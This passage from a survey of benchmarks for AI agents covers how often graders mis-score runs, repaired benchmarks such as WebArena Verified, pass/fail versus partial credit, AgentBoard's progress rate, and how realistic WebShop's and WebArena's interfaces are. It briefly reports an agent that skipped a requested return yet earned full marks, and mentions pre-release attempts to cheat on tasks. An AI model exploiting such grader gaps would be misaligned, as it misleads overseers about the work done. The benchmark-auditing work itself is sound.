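### How often the graders are wrong

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Of these, 23 came from WebArena and the rest from other tests of web browsing, office software and desktop control. Two language models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, judged each run from its full record, including screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed, without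 seeing the models' labels.

Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%) were wrongly counted as failures. In 16 cases, the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was impossible, for example because the search engine required visitors to prove they were human.

On WebArena, the grader rejected acceptable work in 5 of the 23 runs it marked as failures (21.7%). In one of these runs, the agent had correctly identified the five posts among a forum's top ten that recommended a single book.

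The WebArena figure is based on 23 runs, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. On the 104 runs that all four judges reviewed, the share each judge considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The audit covers only recorded failures, so it can't detect runs that passed when they should have failed.

Even so, errors of this size matter. If 21.7% of an agent's recorded failures are really successes, a reported success rate of 60% should be about 69%. At the ends of the plausible range for that share, the corrected rate would be 64% or 77%.

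The share of wrong failures also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose a grader rejects one correct solution in ten:

- An agent that really solves 50 of 100 tasks gets credit for 45. Of its 55 recorded failures, 5 (9%) are wrong.
- An agent that really solves 90 gets credit for 81. Of its 19 recorded failures, 9 (47%) are wrong.

A grader that was good enough for the agents of 2023 can therefore hide much of what separates today's best ones.

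In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) audited 496 tasks from four benchmarks in which agents call software tools, looking for both runs wrongly passed and runs wrongly failed. Three experts spent 89 hours reading the full records and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%). The disagreement rate ranged from 9.8% on τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customer requests, to 30.5% on LiveMCPBench, where a language model does the grading. None of the four is among the six benchmarks compared here, but their grading methods are similar: text matching, checks of a database's state and model judges.

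On τ²-Bench, eight of the eleven errors were successes that the grader marked as failures. In one, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered 708 dollars. The grader looked for "1628", a total that included flights the customer no longer wanted.

In the other three errors, the grader passed runs that should have failed. In one, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without starting a return. The agent got full marks because the grader expected an unchanged database, and an agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged.

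Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The grading model writes new criteria for each task in every run, so both the agent and the grader vary. The standard deviation was 5.4 points. It would be 4.7 if each of the 95 tasks had an independent 69% chance of success in every run, so the scores varied about as much as if no task had a stable result.

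Neither model grading nor text matching is safe by default, though model graders are not always this erratic. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose checking facts with fixed rules and using a model only for qualities such as the tone of a reply. Their own benchmark works this way, and its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases. In the other 19, it was too strict. Its tasks differ from those in the four benchmarks they audited, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

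### Repairing the graders

*WebArena Verified*, a project from the software company ServiceNow, covers all 812 WebArena tasks. Its developers rewrote ambiguous instructions and corrected faulty checks. They also replaced must-include matching with comparisons that depend on the type of answer, so a date or price can appear in different formats. The agent must give its answer in a fixed structure that includes a code for whether it succeeded.

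According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation* page, every task has one check on the agent's final response. Tasks that involve reaching a page or changing something usually also have checks on the network traffic between the browser and the site. This is another way to address the car-in-NYC problem, because the grader can examine what the agent sent to the site. The checks follow fixed rules, so the same run always gets the same grade, which a model judge can't guarantee. Because the instructions and graders both differ from the original's, scores on WebArena Verified aren't comparable with scores on the original.

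*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* sets two conditions, task validity and outcome validity. Its Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns them into questions that an auditor can ask about any benchmark.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built on the checklist to audit Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a command-line terminal. People and models had reviewed the tasks and tried to cheat on them before release, yet 28 still needed repair. In 16 of those, the instructions and the grader didn't match. For example, one grader required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, a requirement missing from the instructions. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package, had changed since the benchmark's release.

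The repairs raised some agents' scores by more than 10 points, but the typical gain was smaller. The line that Buchanan and colleagues fitted to 19 agents implies a gain of about 4.5 points for an agent that started at 60%. The two weakest agents' scores fell. The overall order hardly changed, although some agents moved by up to three places. An unrepaired benchmark may therefore still separate strong agents from weak ones but be unreliable for ranking agents that are close together on a leaderboard.

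Models can do part of the auditing cheaply. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software set-up and asks it to find contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine experts had helped to check, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. One task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical formulas, but its grader searched the list for the drug name "Foscarnet".

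On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified independently, for less than 15 dollars. The models also report problems that may not be real, so a person still has to review the list. In Buchanan and colleagues' audit, 57% of the tasks that the AI auditors flagged were repaired. That figure overstates the auditors' accuracy, because their reports helped to decide which tasks to repair.

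### Pass/fail or graded credit

Even a flawless grader has to report either pass/fail or a finer score. Pass/fail discards a lot of information when most runs fail. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of 100 software engineering tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three other models earned full credit on between 1.0% and 3.8% of their runs, so pass/fail grading would make them look similarly bad. With partial credit, they scored from 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead.

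Failed runs also differ in how close they come to passing. In the tests for *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), runs that scored zero had passed 52% to 66% of their individual checks on average. Stronger agents' failed runs were at the top of that range.

Partial credit is less useful for telling the strongest agents apart. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, from November 2026, attributes this to a ceiling. A pass/fail grader compares a run with a reference, such as an expert's solution, and gives the same mark to every run that reaches it. Partial credit separates only the runs that fall short of the reference, and the leading agents have few of those. The paper compares three scores for the same runs: pass/fail, partial credit up to the reference, and an open-ended measure such as how many times faster the agent's code runs. Benchmarks that could rank the leading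 agents on the open-ended measure could no longer do so under pass/fail, and partial credit generally didn't help.

SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up existing software, is an exception because of how it averages results. Its official score is open-ended, but it was the worst of all at ranking the leading agents. The score is a harmonic mean, which the lowest values dominate. For example, the harmonic mean of a tenfold speed-up and no speed-up (a factor of 1) is only 1.8. A few failed tasks can therefore outweigh all the others, much as 50 puzzles can in AgentBench.

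The argument for keeping pass/fail grading is that a partly correct result may be useless. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can do the work of senior engineers, computes a graded score but ranks models by a strict pass rate over 60 tasks. An attempt fails if it misses any critical criterion. One confident claim that the work doesn't support can be enough to fail it, because a colleague who found such a claim in a report would doubt the rest.

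Graded scores can also mislead about whether a run passed. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) gives agents computer science research tasks and compares their results with a human's. Some runs pass with a final score no better than the human's, and a higher score doesn't guarantee a pass, because a pass requires several measures to reach their targets at once.

WebShop's rule baseline supports strict grading. A reward of 0.75 for red sneakers makes sense as a training signal, but a customer who wanted another colour would return them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* compromises by letting a task's author mark a criterion as a "blocker", which caps the score of any run that misses it at a limit such as 0.60. With colour as a blocker, the red sneakers would earn at most 0.60 instead of 0.75. Separate "gates", such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, carry no credit, so an agent can't trade them for points elsewhere.

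Strict pass/fail grading magnifies grader errors. Suppose a task has ten checks and each wrongly rejects 1% of correct work. With partial credit, a correct run loses 1% of its score on average. If the run must pass every check, it fails 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. Strict grading therefore needs much more reliable checks.

None of the six benchmarks gives extra credit for doing better than the task requires. WebShop's reward and AgentBoard's progress rate both stop at 1, and a TravelPlanner itinerary that costs half the budget gets the same grade as one that barely fits it. Partial credit can distinguish between agents that fail most tasks, including the small models in current training research, but not between agents that can do everything the request asks.

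## What feedback the agent gets during a run

A grader scores a run after it ends. Until then, the agent's only feedback is what the environment returns after each action, and some environments return much more than others.

Chen and colleagues cover this in one column of their comparison, "Feedback provided?", whose undefined entries could refer to several different things.

### Observations, error messages and evaluative feedback

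The request for black-and-blue sneakers under 90 dollars can illustrate three of them:

- An ordinary observation: the agent clicks on a product and gets its page, with a price and a choice of colours.
- An error message: the agent clicks on a colour that the page doesn't offer, and the shop returns a note that this is impossible.
- Evaluative feedback: the agent selects red, and the shop returns a note that the request was for black and blue. WebShop never does this.

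The categories can overlap. In AgentBench's lateral thinking puzzles, the host's answers are ordinary observations, because the agent plays by asking questions, but a "yes" also confirms that the agent is on the right track. Wordle, one of AgentGym's environments, marks the correct letters after every guess. On a real booking website, an error message refusing a one-night stay also shows the agent that it has broken a requirement.

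Researchers can also compute a score after every action without showing it to the agent. Such step scores are useful for analysis and training, but they can't help the agent during a test. AgentBoard's progress rate is one example. The agent's prompt contains a system message, instructions, a worked example, the goal and the history of the run, but not the progress rate.

| Benchmark | Error messages | Evaluative feedback for the agent | Step scores for researchers | Published entry |
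|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Brief | None before the purchase | None | No |
| WebArena | Brief | None | None | No |
| AgentBench | Depends on the environment | Only in the puzzles | Share of correct steps in Mind2Web | No |
| TravelPlanner | Yes | None, though some agents can ask what a day costs | None | Yes |
| AgentBoard | In seven of nine environments | None | Progress rate | Partially |
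| AgentGym | Depends on the environment | Only in games such as Wordle | None, the reward covers a whole run | Partially |

The entries for error messages in WebShop and WebArena describe AgentBoard's versions, because Ma and colleagues rated the messages in all nine AgentBoard environments. The text adventures and the tool environments give detailed messages that include advice on what to do next. WebShop, WebArena, ScienceWorld and BabyAI give less detailed ones. ALFWorld and a set of planning puzzles give none, and the agent learns only that nothing has changed. ALFWorld is also in AgentBench and AgentGym, so agents there may not get error messages either.

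No single meaning of "feedback" makes all six published entries correct. If it means error messages, "No" is wrong for WebShop and WebArena. If it means evaluative feedback for the agent, "No" is right for both and nearly right for AgentBench, but "Yes" is wrong for TravelPlanner and "Partially" is wrong for AgentBoard. The entries probably fit best if "feedback" means any signal from the benchmark that a researcher could pass on to an agent, which is how Chen and colleagues used TravelPlanner's grader.

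### What a TravelPlanner agent sees

When a TravelPlanner agent must find information itself, it gets search results, error messages after invalid calls, and empty results when a city has no flights or attractions on record. The 2024 agents used this feedback poorly. Some searched for flights in the wrong year (the database covers March 2022), got no results and repeated the search until the run ended. Xie and colleagues stop a run after three consecutive failed or repeated actions. Invalid actions accounted for 37.3% of GPT-4-Turbo's errors while gathering information, and repetitive loops for another 6.0%.

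When the researchers supply the information in TravelPlanner, the feedback the agent gets depends on the prompting method. With ReAct or Reflexion, but not with plain prompting or chain of thought, the agent can submit a plan for one day and get back its cost. This cost is the closest TravelPlanner comes to evaluative feedback, although the agent still has to add up the daily costs and compare the total with the budget.

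On the validation requests, GPT-4-Turbo with Reflexion met all the hard constraints, such as the budget, in 40.0% of its plans, compared with 22.2% with plain prompting. But the share that met all the commonsense rules fell from 17.2% to 6.1%, and the final pass rate fell from 4.4% to 3.3%. Reflexion also makes the model criticise its earlier attempts, so the cost tool may not have caused these changes. Still, two agents with scores in the same table may have had different information in this mode.

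In either mode, the agent isn't told during a run which rules its plan breaks. Xie and colleagues encourage researchers to use the grader's results on the 45 training requests, for instance in reinforcement learning, but prohibit "any form of cheating" on the validation and test sets.

### How AgentBoard measures progress

Ma and colleagues compute the progress rate after every action, in one of two ways. When it is possible to compare the current state directly with the goal, the progress rate after step t is

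rₜ = max f(sᵢ, g), over all steps i from 0 to t

When it isn't, they split the goal into K subgoals and use

rₜ = max (1/K) × [f(sᵢ, g₁) + … + f(sᵢ, g_K)], over all steps i from 0 to t

- sᵢ is the state after step i, and g is the goal.
- g₁ to g_K are the subgoals, in order.
- f is a matching score. In the first formula it can be any number from 0 to 1. In the second it is 1 if the agent has reached the subgoal and 0 if it hasn't.
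- max keeps the highest value so far, so progress never falls.

One ALFWorld task is to clean an egg and put it in the microwave. It has four subgoals, each worth 0.25: opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it in the sink and putting it in the microwave. An agent that only wanders around the kitchen scores 0, and one that opens the fridge and takes the egg scores 0.5. If it then puts the dirty egg in the microwave, it stays at 0.5, because the last subgoal in ALFWorld counts only when the environment signals that the task is complete. Detours don't lower the score. Neither does throwing the egg away afterwards, which is a weakness if an agent's mistakes would be hard to undo.

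The sum can grow only if a subgoal still counts after the agent has moved on, as it does in the published runs. In one text adventure, taking a shower raises the progress rate from 0.43 to 0.57, or from three of seven subgoals to four.

The next table compares two invented agents on four tasks with four subgoals each.

| Task | Subgoals reached by agent A | Subgoals reached by agent B |
|---|---|---|
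| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Success rate | 25% | 25% |
| Progress rate | 75% | 31% |

Agents A and B each solve one of the four tasks. A reaches 12 of the 16 subgoals and B reaches 5, so A looks much closer to solving the other three tasks.

Environments without subgoals each need their own matching score. In the planning puzzles, the score is the share of the goal's conditions that currently hold. For example, if block A should be on block B and block B on the table, the score is 0.5 when both blocks are on the table. An agent could therefore earn half credit without moving the blocks if they started there. In the spreadsheet tasks, the score is the share of cells that match a correct sheet.

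In WebShop, the progress rate is the average of three numbers: the best reward available from the products in the search results, the best reward available from the product the agent opened, and the reward for the final selection. If the agent opens the right sneakers but chooses the wrong color, for a final reward of 0.75, the progress rate is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.92.

In WebArena, the score combines the similarity between the current page's URL and the target URL with the share of the required content that appears on the page. The published formula must contain a misprint, because it would give a score of 2 when the URL matches exactly and the task has no required content. Reproducing the score therefore requires the released code.

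An annotator played through each task and wrote its subgoals by hand, recording the observations that mark real progress. Other annotators then checked a sample and found errors in 25% of the sampled text adventures and 10% of the sampled ALFWorld tasks, but none in the sampled web or tool tasks. The team corrected these errors and similar ones elsewhere.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the progress rate agrees with human judgement. Four of them rated 60 runs for each of eight tasks on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, without seeing the automatic score. The correlation between the average rating and the progress rate was above 0.95 on every task. That is very high, but the raters had designed the measure and presumably judged progress by similar criteria.

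### Does the progress rate separate models?

The paper's main example compares two weak models, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b. Their success rates of 2.1% and 3.9% look equally bad, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. Repeated runs by Ma and colleagues weaken this example. The success rates were then 0.6% and 3.6%, each with a spread of 0.2 points or less, so the success rate also separated the two models.

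The text adventures provide better evidence. Of the 19 models, 13 didn't complete a single adventure, so they all have a success rate of zero, but their progress rates ranged from 0 to 20.4%. But there are only 20 adventures, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's progress rate on them varied by 9.7 points either way between runs. Progress rate can therefore distinguish a model that gets a fifth of the way from one that makes no progress, but it can't reliably rank the models in between.

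Progress rate adds little to success rate in the middle of the overall ranking. Four models there had success rates between 19.7% and 20.6% and progress rates between 40.2% and 43.5%. The average progress rate of one of them, GPT-3.5-Turbo, varied by 3.1 points between runs, about as much as the 3.3-point gap between the highest and lowest of the four.

On WebShop, the progress rate separates these two models less clearly than the success rate does. Claude 2 bought exactly the right product 37.8% of the time and Vicuna-13b 21.9%, but their progress rates were 74.6% and 73.3%. A model earns a third of the credit for a sensible search that brings up one good product, and most models can write such a search.

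The two measures can also rank models differently. CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% to 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% to 10.0%), partly because it often failed to issue the "finish" command in the tool tasks. Ma and colleagues see this as an advantage of the progress rate, which is less sensitive to such quirks. But for someone who wants to use the agent, a task that never finishes is a failure. Having both numbers is more useful to researchers who want to know what to fix.

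The most distinctive use of a step score is to show when an agent stalls, which even a finely graded final score can't do. In ALFWorld and the planning puzzles, GPT-4 and Claude 2 kept making progress over 30 steps, while most of the open-weight models stopped after about six. These models are all long superseded, but the analysis works for any agent that fails often enough to have a point where it stalls.

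### Grounding accuracy

AgentBoard also reports grounding accuracy, the percentage of an agent's actions that are valid. A plan to heat an egg fails if the agent writes a command the environment doesn't recognise. Average grounding accuracy ranged from 43.8% for Mistral-7b to 85.6% for GPT-4.

A model that takes valid actions more often than another can still solve fewer tasks. Vicuna-13b had a grounding accuracy of 68.7% and solved 4.3% of tasks, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had 58.9% and solved 16.2%. The most extreme case is in ScienceWorld, where only 22.8% of GPT-4's actions were valid, yet it solved 52.2% of the tasks, more than any other model. Lemur-70b's actions there were valid 47.8% of the time, and it solved 5.6%.

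GPT-4 could do this because an invalid action in AgentBoard uses up one step and the run continues. In AgentBench, an impossible action can end the run. An agent that gets three in four commands wrong would hardly ever finish a science experiment under that rule. So a harness that returns an error message and lets the agent try again tests something different from one that stops.

### Valid routes that the subgoals miss

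Hand-written subgoals are a problem when a task has several good solutions. Ma and colleagues rewrote such tasks until only one set of subgoals remained. In ScienceWorld, for instance, an agent could vaporise a liquid with a stove or a blast furnace, so they changed the instruction to require the stove. They say these changes affect less than 5% of AgentBoard's tasks and don't alter the difficulty.

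The overall figure is right, but nearly all of the changes are in ScienceWorld, where 36 of the 90 tasks (40%) were rewritten. Four BabyAI tasks were also rewritten. The claim about difficulty is also doubtful. One ScienceWorld task was originally to freeze orange juice. The new version names the room and lists a metal pot, a freezer, a thermometer and a fridge as the objects to use, so the agent has less to search for.

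Even the rewritten task may not have a unique solution. Its five subgoals are entering the kitchen, opening the freezer, opening the fridge, taking a temperature reading and producing solid orange juice. An agent that uses the freezer and never opens the fridge would reach four of the five. AgentBoard counts a run as a success only if its progress rate is 1, so this run would count as a failure even though the juice is frozen.

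An agent scored on a single set of subgoals can still explore, backtrack and take detours without losing credit, as long as it passes every checkpoint. The objection to using a single set is strongest for open-ended tasks, where the subgoals depend on what the annotator thought of, and an agent stronger than the annotator is the most likely to find another way.

### Feedback from the grader's own rules

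Chen and colleagues tested how much evaluative feedback helps on TravelPlanner. They used the mode in which the agent starts with all the information. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a plan for each of the 180 validation requests, and 7.2% of the plans passed every check. A feedback generator then reviewed each plan against the commonsense rules, and GPT-4-Turbo revised the plans that had drawn complaints. They repeated this for four rounds with four different sources of feedback:

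| Source of feedback | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from TravelPlanner's grader | 7.2% | 11.7% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7.2% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Random complaints in the right format | 7.2% | 7.2% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

Feedback based on the grader's rules nearly doubled the final pass rate, while GPT-4-Turbo's feedback was no better than random complaints. The models could fix faults once they were told about them, but they couldn't find the faults themselves. They overlooked real violations and reported false ones, so the reviser changed plans that had been fine. In the first round, revisions based on the grader's rules improved 46.1% of the plans and made 1.1% worse, while those based on GPT-4-Turbo's feedback improved 34.4% and made 25.0% worse.

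A change from 7.2% to 13.9% is only about 12 more plans out of 180, but the intermediate results support it. With the grader's rules, the share of plans that met all eight commonsense rules rose from 32.2% to 59.4%. The final pass rate rose less because the feedback didn't cover hard constraints such as the budget, and the share of plans that met every hard constraint stayed close to 20%.

The 13.9% isn't comparable with the TravelPlanner scores of agents that had no reviewer, because the feedback came from the evaluation code that later graded the plans. That feedback identified exactly which checks each plan would fail. Other agents have to find these problems unaided, which is much of what TravelPlanner tests. The reviser's prompt also included rules that the benchmark deliberately leaves unstated, such as the minimum stay. Chen and colleagues disclose this and call the rule-based source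 an "oracle". The result shows how much a perfect reviewer would have helped the models of 2024.

Their last experiment used feedback in training instead. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model that passed none of the requests beforehand. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 45 human-written plans raised the final pass rate to 3.9%. In the other version, each training example also included the grader's verdict on the plan, good or bad. At test time, the researchers put a verdict of "success" on every rule into the prompt, so that the model would write the kind of plan that had received such verdicts. This version reached 8.3%.

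The comparison has a large confound because the version with feedback trained on 14,800 examples and the other on 45. Some of the gain may come just from training on 300 times as many plans, and no run tested this by using equally many plans without verdicts. The trained model is easier to compare with other agents than the revised plans are, because nobody corrects it during the test.

### Estimating the value of a step

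Few environments give a signal for each step, and labelling subgoals by hand is slow. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, estimate the value of an action by playing the rest of the task several times. After the action, a fixed model called the scorer continues from the same point N times, and the average final reward becomes the value of the action:

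r_step(sₜ, aₜ) = (1/N) × [r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N]

r₁ to r_N are the final rewards of the N continuations. Xiong and colleagues use N = 5. For example, if an agent opens one product and the five continuations earn 1, 0.75, 1, 0.5 and 1, the click is worth 0.85. If it opens another product and the continuations earn 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5, that click is worth 0.5.

They use these values to find mistakes for training. The agent follows an expert's run up to some step, then continues alone. If its action is worth clearly less than the expert's and the run ends worse, the two continuations become a training example in which the expert's is preferred. With Llama-2-7B, the average reward on WebShop rose to 71.3, compared with 67.4 for an earlier method that contrasts only whole runs. Without the step comparisons, the new method reached 66.4, so they seem to account for the improvement. The new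 method took three times as long to train as the earlier one, and both results are the best of several training rounds, which inflates them a little.

To check the estimates, they compared pairs of WebShop actions, using AgentBoard's page scores to determine which action was better. The estimates agreed with the page scores up to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test excluded close calls by including only pairs with an estimated difference of more than 0.35.

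Estimated values avoid the problem of the unopened fridge, since any route that leads to a good result gets a high value. But they depend on the scorer, because a clever first move gets a low value if the scorer is too weak to follow it up. Consistent with this, the most accurate estimates came from the model that was best at WebShop. The method also needs an environment that can return to the same point repeatedly, which is possible in a simulated shop but usually not on a live website.

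### Learning from ordinary observations

Even plain observations contain a lot of information about whether an action was sensible. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on them without any reward. At each step of an expert's run, the agent proposes alternative actions, which the researchers carry out, recording what the environment returns. In one version, the agent then learns to predict these results. In the other, it explains why the expert's action was better and trains on the explanation together with that action.

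One of their eight environments is TravelPlanner, which they treat as a task of many steps. The agent chooses from a fixed list of permitted actions at each point instead of writing a whole itinerary at once. The final scores in percent were:

| Model | No training | Copying experts | Predicting results | Explaining mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 19.4 | 28.3 | 32.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0 | 16.7 | 22.2 | 31.7 |
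| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |

Every score corresponds to a whole number of plans out of 180, which matches the size of the validation set. Explaining mistakes raised Llama-3.1-8B's result from 31 plans to 58, a gain too large to be chance.

These results aren't comparable with GPT-4-Turbo's much lower 4.4% in 2024, because GPT-4-Turbo had no training on the task and had to write a whole itinerary at once from the information it was given. Llama-3.1-8B reached 17.2% here after training to copy experts, while Chen and colleagues got only 3.9% from the closely related Llama-3-8B when it had to write whole plans. The training data may also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the format alone. Still, a TravelPlanner score now needs a note on whether the agent worked step by step.

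A control experiment on WebShop shows that the observations matter. Llama-3.1-8B reached a success rate of 47.3% when trained to copy experts. Also training it on explanations written without seeing the results of alternative actions lowered the rate to 25.0%, while explanations based on the observed results raised it to 58.2%. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, the approach raised the same model's success rate only from 4.9% to 8.5%.

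### Subgoals judged by a model

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) keeps AgentBoard's idea of subgoals but writes them as plain sentences, such as "the agent should turn on the wifi". A language model reads the record of the run and decides which subgoals the agent met, and progress is again the share met. The judge needs no access to the environment, so the same method works for many kinds of task. Chong and colleagues tried it on two benchmarks in which an agent helps a simulated customer or phone user.

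They also measure how quickly progress comes, in two ways. One is the area under the curve of progress against conversation turns, and the other is the final progress divided by the number of turns it took. For instance, two agents might both complete a task in four turns, with these shares of the subgoals reached after each turn:

| Agent | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Area under the curve | Progress per turn |
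|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The area favours agent A, which is reasonable if early progress makes later steps easier, as when a web search narrows the options. Progress per turn scores both agents equally, which is fairer when the order doesn't matter, as in booking a flight and a hotel.

Using a model as the judge brings back the reliability problems of model grading. Chong and colleagues run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. They also write the subgoals in advance, which removes one source of variation, whereas the judge in LiveMCPBench generates new criteria for every run. Their judge still has only the record to work from and can't check the state of the environment. Their headline figures use the best of several attempts at each task, so they aren't comparable with AgentBoard's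 progress rates.

Subgoals written as plain sentences can be more flexible, because a judge can accept a result that an exact text match would reject. The objection about alternative routes remains, because some of the notes specify which tools the agent should call and in what order, and an agent that reaches the same result in a different order would lose credit.

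## How realistic the interfaces are

Chen and colleagues give each benchmark's interface a one-word realism rating, which again covers several properties. An interface is how an agent sees its environment and which actions it may take. For example, a simulated shop can stock real products but have no shopping cart, and a recorded web page can look exactly like the original even though most of its links don't work.

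Other classifications have the same trouble. The survey *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) sorts web benchmarks on a single scale, from synthetic pages through semi-realistic simulations to real-world systems. It discusses WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software, at the real-world end, while *FutureWorld* (2026) lists WorkArena among the static and closed environments. Much of the disagreement goes away if realism has five parts:

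- Content: do the products, posts and files come from the real world?
- Functions: how much of what the real site or program does also works in the benchmark?
- Presentation: does the agent see what a person would see, or a simplified text?
- Actions: can the agent do whatever a user could, or does it pick from a short list?
- Disturbances: does the agent meet the nuisances of live systems, such as outages, redesigned pages and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that a visitor solves to prove they are human)?

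| Benchmark | Content | Functions | Presentation | Actions | Disturbances | Published entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Real products | Few | Simplified text | 2 kinds | None | Yes |
| WebArena | Real data, sampled | Most | Page outline, HTML or screenshot | 12 kinds | None | Yes |
| AgentBench | Mostly real | Complete in the terminal and databases, few elsewhere | Raw output, HTML or game text | From any command to a short list | None | Yes |
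| TravelPlanner | Stored records, requests written for the benchmark | Look-ups only | Text records | Six look-up tools and a notebook, or none | None | No |
| AgentBoard | Websites and tools in 59% of tasks | Varies | Text | Varies | Possibly, through online tools | Partially |
| AgentGym | Websites, tools and databases in 45% of tasks | Varies | Text | Varies | Some, through online services | Yes |

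### WebShop's real products and simplified pages

WebShop uses real product listings that Yao and colleagues took from Amazon. The products cover fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food, and have 842,849 different options and descriptions that average 263 words, so the agent has to deal with the way sellers write. One request is for white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. A human shopper got poor results with those words, searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades", and found a product with the size option 66"w x 66"h. The trained agent searched for shades 65 inches wide, bought one of the results without choosing a size, and earned a reward of 0.2.

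The shop that lists these products is much simpler than Amazon. It has four types of page, with no cart, account or order history, and the agent can only search or choose a button.

In WebShop, people shopped on ordinary HTML pages in a browser, while the models read a "simple" version without the page's formatting code. On the same requests, expert shoppers succeeded 59.6% of the time and the best model 29.1%. Yao and colleagues didn't test either group on the other's version, so the results don't show how much of the gap the interface explains.

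WebShop tested whether skill in the simulated shop carries over to real ones. It ran three agents on amazon.com and ebay.com without further training, using 100 of the test requests, and scored their purchases by hand with its own reward formula. Each cell below gives the task score, then the success rate.

| Agent | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: buy the first search result | 45.6 / 9.6% | 45.8 / 19% | 31.7 / 7% |
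| Trained to copy people | 59.9 / 29.1% | 61.5 / 27% | 58.2 / 21% |
| Trained to copy people, then on the reward | 62.4 / 28.7% | 65.9 / 25% | 62.3 / 21% |
| People | 82.1 / 59.6% | 88.2 / 65% | 79.7 / 40% |

The agents rank in the same order by task score on all three sites, and the trained agents' scores drop little or not at all outside the simulator. This is better evidence of realism than any resemblance between the pages. The success rates are less conclusive. On Amazon, the rule succeeds on 19% of the 100 requests and the agent trained on the reward on 25%, a gap of only about one standard error that could easily be chance. The 14-point gap on eBay is probably real.

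Amazon is also the easier of the two tests, because WebShop's products came from there. And the agents never saw the real pages of either site as a visitor would. A translation program turned each page into WebShop's simple format, so the agents could keep their two kinds of action. The experiment shows that the trained agents could handle unfamiliar listings and a different search engine. It can't show that they could handle a real page. (They were at least fast: under 8 seconds a purchase on Amazon, against 815 for people.)

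### Why WebShop is rated both realistic and unrealistic

Chen and colleagues' "Yes" for WebShop contradicts a comparison in the WebArena paper. Zhou and colleagues mark WebShop as interactive and able to check whether a task was actually completed, but not as realistic or as a source of diverse human tasks.

Both ratings of WebShop are defensible. "Yes" is reasonable because WebShop uses real products and descriptions, has a version that opens in a browser, and agents' skills partly transfer from it to Amazon. Zhou and colleagues object that simplified environments offer only part of the functionality of real ones, which limits the possible tasks. For example, one WebArena task is to find out when the user last bought shampoo, which would be impossible in WebShop because it keeps no record of past orders.

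WebArena's shop adds an account, a purchase history and the other features of a working shop to what WebShop offers. The difference can't be mainly about content, because Zhou and colleagues thank Yao for providing WebShop's raw Amazon data. The two shops presumably sell some of the same products.

Their comparison also lists Mind2Web as realistic but not interactive. Its pages are copies of real ones, so their content is realistic, but the agent can't go anywhere that the people who recorded them didn't go. A reader who wants a single measure of realism has to decide how to weigh faithful content against interactivity.

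### WebArena's working copies

Zhou and colleagues chose their four kinds of site by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They built one site of each kind on open-source software that real sites also use, and filled it with data from real sites of the same kind. The code-hosting site runs on GitLab's code and includes both popular projects with many open issues and small personal ones. The agent also has a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of English Wikipedia, and can keep several tabs open. On each site, it acts as a user with particular permissions and a history. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, work out a route on the map, and write it into a file in a code repository.

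At each step the agent gets the page's address, the list of open tabs and the contents of the current tab. Researchers can supply those contents in three ways:

- the page's HTML code
- a screenshot
- the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that lists each visible element with its role (such as link or button), its text and its properties.

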